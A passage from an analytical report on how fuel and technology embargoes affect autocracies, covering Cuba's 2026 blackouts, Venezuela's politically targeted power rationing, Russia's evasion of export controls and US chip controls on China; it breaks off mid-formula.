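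Washington then made an exception that, from 25 February, let American companies sell fuel to private businesses and individuals in Cuba, but not to the state or the armed forces. By the end of September they had shipped 2.76 million barrels, according to figures from the Cuban news site 14ymedio cited in The Rio Times' *US Fuel Sales to Cuba Fall 39% in September* (2026). That is about 10,000 barrels a day, or a tenth of what the island needs. To get this fuel, the Cuban government gave up its six-decade monopoly by letting small firms import fuel, licensing almost 200 businesses to sell it wholesale and renting out state petrol stations.

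### Blackouts, food and protest

Cuba's grid failed repeatedly in 2026. Diario de Cuba's *Con la Guiteras apagada, Cuba vive este viernes su mayor déficit eléctrico* (2026) reported that the state utility expected more than 70 percent of the island to be without power at the evening peak on 26 June. In early July the whole system collapsed, leaving 9.6 million people without power, and two days later the shortfall reached a record 2,341 megawatts. By the start of December the system had collapsed completely nine times that year, according to América TeVé's *Díaz-Canel promete desarrollo, empleo y “justicia social* (2026).

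The peak shortfall had eased by then to about 1,700 or 1,800 megawatts on most reported days, still more than 60 percent of demand. Cooler weather probably helped. Cuba has over 1,000 megawatts of solar panels, but demand peaks in the evening, when they produce nothing.

Cuba's blackouts had other causes besides lack of fuel. The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) lists three generating units out of action on 1 December because of breakdowns and four more in maintenance. The grid had also collapsed several times in 2024 and 2025, when Venezuelan and Mexican oil was still arriving. It was already close to failure before the fuel cut, and no one has convincingly separated the effects of the cut from those of the grid's poor condition.

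Black-market petrol in Cuba reached $10 a litre in the spring, about the average monthly state wage. More than 100,000 people were waiting for surgery by November and 3.5 million faced water shortages, according to YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026). Entrevue's *Cuba under Embargo* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization had confirmed the first fall in life expectancy since the 1950s. It also reports that the government could no longer supply the monthly basket of food that the ration book had promised every household since 1962. Cuba's government has therefore largely lost the hold over families that rationing gave Saddam Hussein.

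Even so, no mass uprising followed. Protests grew along with the blackouts in June, but Entrevue judged in November that the year's unrest did not compare with July 2021, when thousands marched in towns across the island. Police surveillance had increased, and prosecutors were pursuing Yoani Sánchez, who edits 14ymedio. Cuba has also lost a large part of its population to emigration since 2021, including many of the people most likely to protest.

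Miguel Díaz-Canel was still Cuba's president on 2 December 2026, when he opened an energy conference in a Havana hotel. According to Al Momento's column, the head of the CIA had met Raúl Castro's grandson in Havana in May, and the talks stalled when Washington asked for Díaz-Canel to leave office. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has conceded that change may take years.

Cuba's leaders have some reason to think they can wait. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, both Cuba and North Korea lost most of their subsidised oil within a few years. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third and North Korea had a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, yet neither government fell. The UN's regional economic commission forecast that Cuba's economy would shrink by 10.3 percent in 2026. That is less than in the 1990s, but several bad years had left Cubans with less to fall back on.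 They also no longer had Fidel Castro, who had led the revolution, to ask them for patience.

### The case against the cut-off, and Washington's defence

Gordon (2026) argued in *Siege Warfare by Other Means*, published in the law and security journal *Lawfare*, that the measures had reduced Cuba to a preindustrial state and that Washington was using misery to bring about regime change. She holds that the Cuban government could not have prevented much of the harm. UN experts have warned of collective punishment, which means making a whole population suffer for what its rulers do.

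Under international law, a state may generally refuse to trade with another and may seize illegal exports in its own ports. In October, for example, American officials announced that they had stopped 90 cargoes in Florida and Texas bound for a sanctioned Cuban state company. Stopping other countries' ships at sea is much harder to justify, because a blockade is lawful only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Coast Guard off Cuba lacks the Security Council authority that the fleet off Iraq had.

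The Trump administration blames the crisis entirely on the Cuban government and presents Cuba's ties with Russia and China as an extraordinary threat to the United States. It can also point to the fuel it allows private firms to buy, and to Rubio's offer of $100 million in food and medicine on condition that GAESA, the Cuban military's business group, did not control the aid.

Neither side's account of the causes is fully right. Gordon claims that the government could have done little, but this leaves out years of neglected maintenance at the power stations. Washington also bears responsibility for the effects of a fuel shortage that it set out to create. Entrevue quotes Trump as promising that there would be "no more oil or money going to the island, zero". The exemption for private buyers softens the policy, but a tenth of the country's fuel cannot run its hospitals and water pumps, and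 the state, which owns most of them, may not buy any. If Rubio is right that change could take years, the harm will probably grow, because death rates rose the longer sanctions lasted in the worldwide estimates by Rodríguez and colleagues.

### Who goes without

A ruler who loses half his fuel can take the whole loss from civilians. Suppose the security forces normally use a share *s* of the country's fuel and the sender cuts off a share *L*. If the ruler gives his forces everything they used before, civilians lose

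$$\frac{L}{1-s}$$

of their own supply. The forces go short only once *L* is greater than 1 − *s*. Cuba's own oil and the American sales together come to about 37,000 barrels a day, so the country has lost around 63 percent of what it needs. If the police and army used 5 percent before the cut, which is only a guess, civilians would lose 66 percent of their supply instead of 63 and the forces would lose nothing. A sender would have to stop 95 percent of all fuel before the first patrol car ran dry.

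The ruler's position is somewhat worse than the arithmetic suggests, because one fuel can't always replace another. Most of Cuba's own crude is heavy and goes to power stations. Police cars need petrol or diesel, and the American sales to private firms have been the only regular fuel imports since January.

Washington has tried to keep the Cuban government from choosing who goes without fuel by selling only to private buyers, but this has partly failed. 14ymedio says that official vehicles still get fuel through front men in private importing firms. Al Momento reports that documents from CIMEX, GAESA's retail chain, show that at least 16 of its 21 fuel suppliers were small private companies.

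The security forces would not need to divert much fuel. Five thousand vehicles that each burned 20 litres a day would use about 630 barrels a day. That is about one-fifteenth of the roughly 9,600 barrels of petrol and diesel that American companies shipped each day in September, when shipments were low. Washington would need inspectors inside Cuba to check where every barrel ends up, and it has none there.

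Electricity is harder to reserve for the police than petrol. A utility cuts off a whole circuit at a time, so a police station usually loses power along with the street around it unless it shares a line with a hospital or another protected site. When the entire grid collapses, only buildings with generators have power, so the police need diesel for generators as well as cars.

There is little evidence about who kept electricity in Cuba. *Cubans Criticize Díaz-Canel's Performance While Country Faces Fuel Shortage* (Ramirez, 2026) reported cuts of up to 15 hours a day in Havana in July, and cuts lasting up to 87 hours in some provinces. A government worried about unrest would favour the capital, where ministries, embassies and the largest potential crowds are. The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it, because they are worst cases rather than averages, and Havana may also have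 better lines and closer power stations.

### Venezuela's rationing schedule

Better evidence comes from Venezuela. Real Instituto Elcano's *Blackouts in Venezuela* describes how a failure on the main transmission line from the Guri dam on 7 March 2019 cut off power in all 23 states, for more than five days in most of the country. At the time, many governments recognised Maduro's rival, Juan Guaidó, as president. At the start of April, Maduro's government published a schedule of regular power cuts that exempted some places.

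*Autocrats in crisis mode* (Morales-Arilla, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, tested whether politics had shaped the schedule. Morales-Arilla expected that it had. He reasoned that everyone has an economic grievance in a crisis, but a ruler's opponents also have a political one, so they are harder to placate. The ruler can placate both groups in a mild crisis, but in a severe one he does better to protect his supporters and use force against everyone else, because a protest that only opponents join is small enough to suppress.

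Morales-Arilla measured how badly the first blackout hit each of 1,076 parishes by comparing satellite images of their lights at night before and during it. He measured support for the government by the 2012 vote for Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor. He also allowed for poverty, population density and each parish's place on the grid, since some areas are technically easier to supply. He left out Caracas because it was obviously a special case.

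The parishes that had lost the most light in March were more likely to face rationing in April, which could be a purely technical matter. But the link depended on how people had voted. If *z* is a parish's support for Chávez, in standard deviations above or below the average, then one standard deviation more exposure to the blackout changed its chance of escaping rationing by about

$$-4.3 + 3.4\,z$$

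percentage points. In a parish one standard deviation below the average in its support, the chance fell by 7.7 points. In one that was equally far above, it fell by less than one point, so government supporters hardly paid for being in a badly hit area.

Lights at night followed the same pattern. The first failure dimmed government and opposition areas alike, after adjusting for their place on the grid, and the gap between them opened in April, when the schedule began. The paper therefore shows that the government spared its supporters from the later cuts, not that it reconnected them first, as people sometimes say. Protests also rose mainly in badly hit opposition areas, from about four weeks after the blackout, though these estimates are imprecise. Morales-Arilla reports that killings by the security forces rose there too.

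Government support on its own had no clear link with rationing until he adjusted for the grid, when a strong link appeared, so this result calls for caution. The difference in how exposure affected the two kinds of parish matters more, and it was almost the same size with and without the adjustment. It also held when he allowed for army barracks, oil production and mobile coverage, so the schedule was not merely protecting soldiers or oil wells.

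The study is good evidence that an autocrat will pass a shortage on to his opponents when he can tell where they live. It does not show that Maduro could have kept every policeman supplied, because he was dividing electricity between groups of citizens, and officers stationed in an opposition parish had the same power cuts as their neighbours. Cuba's government would find this harder to do because one-party elections don't reveal where its opponents live, although it does have informers.

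### Signs of a shortage in the security forces

If fuel denial had reached a regime's security forces, outsiders would notice some of the effects. Patrol cars would disappear from the streets, or officers would arrive at protests late and on foot. Street cameras would go dark during power cuts. Mobile networks would fail as the batteries at their masts ran down, and the police could no longer trace phones or receive informers' reports.

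Only the last of these is well documented, and the evidence comes from Venezuela. Morales-Arilla cites Monash University measurements showing that Maracaibo, in the badly hit north-west, lost more of its internet connections than the other cities in the study, both during the blackout and through April and May 2019. This would have hampered any police work that relied on the network, but it would have hampered protesters at least as much, since the police had radios.

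Accounts of Cuba in 2026 describe hospitals, water, food and the grid in detail, but they do not document police patrols stopped for lack of fuel or police cameras without power. This is only weak evidence that the police were unaffected, because the government does not publish such information and a reporter who asked about fuel at a police garage would risk arrest. Gordon writes that all transport in the country collapsed, which taken literally would include police transport, but the available evidence suggests that the police kept working. They were watching people more closely in November than before the cut, and official vehicles were still getting fuel.

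North Korea's surveillance cameras have mostly kept working because the state never installed any in the places with the worst power supply. Cuba's cameras, phone masts and police computers use far less electricity than the city around them, so even during power cuts that empty the hospitals, a few generators and a small supply of diesel could keep them running.

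## Russia since 2022: chips, aircraft parts and facial recognition under export controls

Russia bought many of its chips, machine tools and aircraft from countries that stopped selling them after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and eight other governments imposed export controls to weaken Russia's army and arms industry, not to unseat Vladimir Putin. The controls also covered the kind of chips police use for facial recognition on the Moscow metro.

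Russia is a much harder target than Iraq or Cuba because it has its own large industry, oil income, and a land border of more than 4,000 kilometres with China, which did not join the export controls.

### How the controls reach foreign goods

When Washington barred computer sales to South Africa's police, American firms could still supply them with equipment made abroad. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap, at least on paper. It applies US law to goods that a foreign company makes abroad if those goods are the direct product of American software or technology. Most advanced chips qualify, because the factories that make them use American software or machinery. A Taiwanese firm that has reason to know its chips are going to Russia therefore needs an American licence to sell them. *Foreign Direct Product Rules for Russia*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists the sectors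 covered, including chips, computers, telecommunications, sensors, navigation equipment and aircraft.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Broad New Export Controls Imposed on Russia* describes two such rules from 2022. The general rule excluded goods not on the American control list, including many consumer products. A stricter one covered sales to Russian military buyers. The general rule depends on what the seller knows, and a wholesaler in Hong Kong may not ask where a trader in Kazakhstan will send the goods.

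Customs officers cannot check everything with equal care, so the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked with the EU, Britain and Japan to draw up the common high-priority list, which has 50 customs codes for goods that Russia especially wants for its weapons. The EU has also kept adding goods to its wider bans, and Covington's *EU Adopts Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2026) mentions explosives and specialised lubricants among the additions of April 2026.

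### What Russia still imports

The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics tracks Russia's imports of the goods on this list. As a Ukrainian institute, it has an interest in the result, but it is open about the weaknesses of its data. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock 2026) uses other countries' reported sales to Russia, because Russia no longer publishes detailed customs figures. Imports fell to well under half their earlier level right after the invasion, then partly recovered from late 2022. Their value stayed down by more than half for a long time, although the arms industry needed more of these goods than before. China's share of these imports rose from between 25 and 30 percent to about 75 percent.

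The results differ a great deal between the list's tiers. The table combines findings from the tracker's first two editions.

| Tier | Goods | What happened to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the main source, but sold far less than Dutch suppliers had |
| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and passive electronics | Western exports of network gear to Russia's customs-union partners rose |
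| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | Chinese firms replaced some goods fully and others only in part |
| 3.B | Bearings, optics and other mechanical parts | Probably little decline, thanks to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia pays well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports grew, mostly from China |

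The findings of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, were much less encouraging for the sanctioning countries. According to FREE Network's summary, Russia imported $12.5 billion of high-priority goods in 2023, just 2 percent less than before the war. bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed* reports that Russia bought about 40 percent of the total indirectly.

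Gaps in the data probably explain much of this disagreement. The tracker has no figures for the United Arab Emirates, and Risinger and colleagues concede that records of individual shipments into Russia show more trade than exporters report. The real fall was therefore probably smaller than the tracker suggests, at least in 2023. Complete shipment records are not available for later years.

*The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a Bank of Finland paper, describes three ways round the bans. Russian firms can buy from countries that did not impose them, and middlemen can re-export Western goods. A shipper can also declare that a cargo is only in transit through Russia and then unload it there. The French research centre CEPII (2025) found a general shift in Russian imports towards countries that had not imposed sanctions.

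It is hard to tell how much of the new trade consists of Western goods. Turkey, Hong Kong and the Emirates buy so many of these goods from the West that re-exports to Russia are hard to distinguish from legitimate purchases. The KSE Institute (2026) acknowledges that even for China, public trade data do not separate Chinese products from Western ones passing through.

Pressure can close some of these routes quickly. India's sales of tier 3.A goods to Russia rose from at most about $10 million in an average month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July 2024, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for such goods. Malaysia's sales also collapsed after August, but there was no comparable fall in China's.

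### A higher price or a shortage

Chinese sellers have charged Russia more because it lacks alternatives. The Moscow Times (2025) reports a study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 percent. In the tracker's second edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate that Russia paid a premium of about 300 percent in 2025, or about four times what China's other customers paid.

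The two figures are closer than they look, because the Finnish study measured the change since 2021, when Russia already paid more than others by the KSE Institute's count. A buyer who paid twice the ordinary price in 2021 would have paid about 3.4 times the ordinary price after those increases (2 × 1.87 ÷ 1.09).

Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price across all its suppliers for most of the war, and that premium seems to have declined recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such estimates depend heavily on how analysts handle outliers and mixed units.

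A buyer who faces a higher price can still get the goods by giving up something else, while in a shortage some buyers go without. To tell them apart, one has to separate spending *V* from average price *P*, since the quantity *Q* changes by

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0} = \frac{V_1/V_0}{P_1/P_0}.$$

If prices rose by 40 percent and spending fell to 45 percent of its old level, roughly what the tracker implies, Russia would be getting 32 percent as many goods as before. With the same price rise and Bruegel's figure for 2023, it would be getting 70 percent.

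Price alone doesn't reliably show which goods are scarce. Chinese firms charge a premium of nearly 300 percent for computer-controlled machine tools, yet these are the only tier in which Russian imports have grown. The Chinese premium for tier 1 chips is among the smallest, but Russia has never replaced the supply it used to buy through the Netherlands. Russia seems to have expected this problem, because its monthly purchases of tier 1 chips through the Netherlands tripled to $63 million in December 2021.

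Russia can afford the higher prices. If it had paid 50 percent over the world price for all $12.5 billion of its imports in 2023, the overcharge would have been about $4 billion, compared with military spending of over $100 billion that year. A Western sanctions official told the Financial Times that the markups limit what Moscow can buy, which must be partly true for an army that needs millions of components.

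### Keeping Western aircraft flying

Civil aviation is the clearest test of a spare-parts embargo because flight-tracking websites show which aircraft are still flying. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying Russia in March 2022. Russian airlines kept hundreds of leased aircraft by moving them onto the Russian register without their owners' consent.

The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, in *Санкції спрацювали, літаків не вистачає*, gives the Russian regulator's figures for October 2025. Airlines had 1,135 aircraft, of which 1,088 were officially airworthy. About 700 Boeing and Airbus aircraft were still in service because of parts brought in through third countries or taken from other planes.

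In June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines, or 19 percent, were out of service, as reported in Info.sk's *Rusko*. Industry sources cited in Infostart's *Nagy a baj Oroszországban, tíz repülőből kettő működésképtelen* (2026) say that about 10 percent are normally on the ground for repair at any time. By that measure, the airlines had about 63 more aircraft out of service than usual after four years of embargo. The count excludes planes they had already retired or stripped completely.

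The shortage affected airlines unevenly. Aeroflot's state-controlled group had grounded 37 of its 349 aircraft, or 11 percent, which is close to normal. The other eight airlines had grounded 29 percent. Aeroflot may get parts first, just as the police get fuel first in a country short of oil. But The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that airlines with more of the newest Western aircraft have struggled most to find engines and workshops. S7, the largest private airline, had grounded 32 Airbus A320neo-family jets because of engine trouble. The embargo may not be the only cause, since a manufacturing fault in one of the A320neo's two engine types has grounded hundreds of aircraft elsewhere.

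Russia has not had to ground most of its Western fleet, despite predictions in 2022 that it soon would. Russian experts quoted by Info.sk called the 2026 figures quite good for an industry under sanctions, though they expected retirements to speed up from 2027. The long-haul fleet has shrunk faster than the Russian transport ministry forecast in 2022, when it expected 52 jets to remain by 2030. Fewer than 60 of the 93 wide-body Boeings and Airbuses were flying by February 2026, according to *Viranomaiset myöntävät* on the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset.

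Russian factories have not filled the gap. Dagens' *Russia’s Passenger Aircraft Fleet Faces Severe Shortages* reports that they delivered 13 of the 127 aircraft planned for 2023 to 2025, and that airlines brought ten old planes out of storage. Ural Airlines announced that it would dismantle and overhaul its A320s itself, without Airbus certification. In autumn 2026, Moscow asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). These would also be Boeings or Airbuses, so Vietnamese airlines would risk sanctions.

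Incident counts are much less reliable. 24 Канал reports more than 800 faults in the first eleven months of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier, while Dagens reports 319 for 2025, presumably because they define a fault differently. The regulator's inspections are more informative. Between 2023 and 2025 the regulator grounded over 480 aircraft for safety violations, and it recorded forged maintenance and repairs by unauthorised firms. Some of the planes still flying would probably not pass inspection elsewhere, so the number out of service understates the embargo's effect.

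The United States has loosened its embargo on Belarus, Russia's closest ally. In September 2025 it allowed some flights by eight aircraft of Belavia, the Belarusian airline, and exports of some lower-risk items for those aircraft, according to Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025). This could open another route for parts into Russia, though there is no public evidence that it has.

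### Face matching on the Moscow metro

*Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a Reuters article by Lena Masri, describes how the Moscow police were using the city's cameras a year into the war. A camera photographs each passenger at the ticket gate. Software converts the face into numbers, compares them with those of people on a watch list, and alerts police in the station if there is a match. Officers reached the people Masri interviewed within seconds or minutes.

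Police had mostly used facial recognition to find people after protests, but in 2022 they began stopping critics on their way to one. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in a square with an anti-war poster, was on the watch list, and police detained him in the metro five times between May and September. The monitoring group OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions that year, and each one still required police officers to carry it out. None of the 29 people Masri interviewed was charged, and several said officers had told them they were being detained to keep them from protesting.

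Three Russian companies and one Belarusian company supplied the facial recognition software. At least three of the four had used chips from the American firms Nvidia or Intel. Both firms say they stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022, but customs records show that at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products arrived through third parties between April and October. At least 57 of those shipments contained graphics processors, which speed up face matching. Intel products worth at least $457 million arrived over the same months. There is no public evidence that any of these chips went to the police.

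There is also no good evidence of what hardware the system runs on now. It may use computers bought before 2022, smuggled ones, Chinese ones or a mixture. The software was much less of a problem because its makers were local and stayed in Russia. The EU sanctioned two of them, NtechLab and Tevian, in July 2023, as The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Online gig work is feeding Russia’s surveillance machine* (2024) reports. In October 2023 NtechLab's chief executive said its system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021, according to the investigative site VSquare.

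Moscow's camera network has kept growing since 2022. The city had 160,000 cameras in 2017 and 213,000 in October 2022, the number given in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow government plans to spend over €374m on video surveillance* (2022). By August 2026 it had more than 287,000, about 35 percent more than in October 2022, according to a camera company manager quoted in Крачун's *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями* (2026). Some of the increase may be existing cameras that have joined the system. www1.ru's *Total Video Surveillance* (2025) describes how shops and housing blocks can now connect their own cameras through a cloud service, without buying servers.

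No more than 5 percent of cameras in Russia had facial recognition in 2024, probably because of its high technical requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Russia spends $1B on video surveillance purchases*. Scarce processors could be one reason for the low share, but so could cost. Provincial cities are adding facial recognition anyway. Voronezh added it to more than 450 of its roughly 7,000 cameras after signing a 57.1 million rouble contract with a St Petersburg company, according to Kommersant's *В Воронеже к 2026 году более 450 камер начали распознавать лица*.

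The system was still running in late November 2026, when the mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, credited it with a steep fall in crime and Putin agreed that it helped a great deal (Lenta.ru, *Путин объяснил снижение преступности в Москве*, 2026). Both men have an interest in presenting it as a success. The system also makes mistakes. In April, cameras in St Petersburg misidentified a Russian rock musician as a wanted Ukrainian, and police pulled his hair to check for a wig before releasing him.

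The state has also found new uses for the network. Infobae's *Vigilancia centralizada* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, describes a photographer who received a military summons and a ban on leaving Russia through a government app. He stopped taking the metro because he was afraid of the cameras. In 2022 thousands of men had escaped the draft by leaving the country. An electronic summons makes that harder without officers having to search for each man.

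The authorities have caused more visible disruption to Moscow's digital services than any supplier has. In March 2026 they suspended mobile internet in much of the city centre for over two weeks, which disabled several of these services. A Russian official told the New York Times that the FSB, the domestic security service, prefers traditional methods of control even when they damage systems that took years to build.

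### Components for a war and for a camera network

An army at war uses up electronics every day. American chips have turned up in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missiles and Shahed drones, which can each be used only once. *The Evolution of the US Russia Sanctions Regime*, published by the Free Russia Foundation, an opposition advocacy group, counts over 200,000 shipments of restricted microelectronics to Russia between 2022 and early 2024.

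Putin said in September 2024 that Russia would build almost 1.4 million drones that year. Most were small drones with a camera, a radio and a processor, and many last for only one flight. One year's output would contain more than four times as many cameras as Moscow's network, which has about 300,000. If each of the city's cameras lasted just five years, Moscow would need 60,000 new ones a year, about 4 percent of the number used in drones.

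Cameras often stay in use until better models are available. Kommersant's *ЦОДД Москвы анонсировал установку 1,6 тыс. «умных» дорожных камер* reports that Moscow plans to replace 1,600 of its 3,700 traffic cameras for 11.4 billion roubles. The stated reason is that new models can also detect drivers using phones or driving on the pavement. An industry association says that camera generations are five to seven years apart, which indicates how quickly cameras become outdated rather than how soon they fail. One expert adds that detecting more offences will require more police staff to approve the fines.

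The processors that analyze the cameras' video are harder to get, but a city needs relatively few. If one graphics processor handles 30 video streams, which is a guess, Moscow would need about 10,000 to run facial recognition on every camera. Replacing a fifth of them each year would cost $20 million at $10,000 apiece, or $80 million at four times that price. Russian state bodies and companies spent about $1.4 billion on video surveillance in 2024, so a markup that hurts a missile factory would have little effect on the police budget.

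The war may even make the police easier to supply, because middlemen who import chips in bulk for weapons can add a few thousand for the interior ministry. It could also make the police harder to supply, since the arms industry competes for the same chips and would probably win.

### A willing supplier next door

The senders struggle to stop re-exports from China to Russia mostly because Russia buys a tiny share of the high-priority goods they export, while China buys a very large one. Risinger and colleagues point out that these re-exports would therefore be impossible to detect in the totals. To stop them reliably, the senders would have to restrict their own sales to China, which would cost them far more than losing the Russian market. Threats to banks worked in India, where the trade with Russia was new and modest. They have not had the same effect on China, which also makes many ordinary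 chips and cameras itself.

China can't supply everything Russia needs. It does not make engines for the A320neo, and its own airlines depend on Western manufacturers for parts, so a Chinese firm that supplied Russia would risk a great deal for a small customer. This is probably the main reason Russian airlines have suffered more than the police. Aircraft engines come from a handful of companies and need their makers' parts and workshops for decades, whereas a camera needs only power and occasional cleaning.

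Russia has become dependent on a single supplier, China. Risinger and Hilgenstock say Russia has little or no alternative to Chinese machine tools and has to accept the price. China could probably do more damage by stopping electronics from crossing its border into Russia than the coalition has done since 2022, but it earns well from the trade and has shown no wish to see Putin fall. Even if China did stop the supply, the cameras already installed in Moscow would keep working until they broke.

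## China: chip controls on a state that makes its own surveillance equipment

Russia was able to replace much of what the West stopped selling by buying it from China. The United States strictly controls sales of computer chips to China, but China makes more surveillance cameras than any other country and writes its own software for them. An embargo could therefore deprive China's police of little, though it may deprive the country's most advanced AI projects of a good deal.

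Training and running the largest AI models takes chips that only a few companies can produce. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of the fast memory. Recognising a face or filtering out a banned phrase takes far less computing. Chips several generations old can do it, and Chinese factories make those in large numbers.

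American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, the main controls have applied to any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and to some weaker ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The processor inside a smart camera might do four trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 32.

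### Four years of chip controls

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia slowed the connections in its best chips and kept selling them to China. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test for connection speed and added a limit on performance density, which is the TPP score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

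Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a second set of limits begins, and its density of about 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2 for weaker chips. It also has very fast memory, which the 2023 limits did not cover. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to this kind of memory and to more chipmaking tools, and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

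Washington reversed direction a year later, in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rules, described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), limited sales to half the number shipped to American customers and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them there.

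Beijing then held up the imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) described an approval in March, but in July a US official still called the sales "minimal". Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. On 17 November its interim chief executive announced that the shipments had stopped, but gave no reason. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), a Georgetown University researcher said that China had by then largely refused delivery.

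Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since at about $30,000 each the chips would be worth around $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold, or the number may be wrong.

Saddam Hussein's government hid its banned imports, but China's government turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell. Chinese leaders evidently thought that relying on American chips was more dangerous than a few years of shortage. They could hardly have risked a shortage if they had needed the chips to keep order.

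### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

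On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to limit remote access to advanced chips. The rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100 chips, to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers chips already installed if the owner later starts renting them to such a customer. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, though American companies are exempt if they report what they receive.

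Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) lists Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Belarus among the countries covered. Their police lose little, because a company can rent several hundred top chips before it reaches the threshold for a licence, and because a security service would be reluctant to keep its files on a computer abroad, for example in Singapore.

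### How many chips China has

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because the evidence consists mostly of court cases, traders' claims and press reports.

A later case suggests that the middle figure was not unreasonably high. *AI in an iron grip*, an article in the exiled Russian news outlet The Insider, describes US charges against a co-founder and executives of the server maker Supermicro over alleged smuggling worth more than 2.5 billion euros. At about $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that would be around 70,000 chips, possibly over more than one year.

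Enforcement has been uneven. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, though the company says it follows American rules. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, the US Treasury secretary said four government agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department had not done so.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The finding casts doubt on The Insider's statement that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei processors. It doesn't prove smuggling, because the developers could have rented Blackwell chips abroad, which was generally legal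 at the time.

Estimates of China's own production differ just as much. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put the number at around 800,000. They may have been counting different things. TSMC had earlier made more than two million pieces of silicon for companies that turned out to be buying for Huawei, which could assemble them into finished chips. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that now makes Huawei's processors, does not publish what share work. It also lacks ASML's most advanced machines, which probably makes each working chip slower and more expensive to produce.

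Memory may limit China more than processors do. A language model reads most of its stored numbers from memory each time it produces a word or part of a word. If the numbers it uses take up *M* gigabytes and the memory delivers *B* gigabytes a second, then it can answer one user at no more than

$$\frac{B}{M}$$

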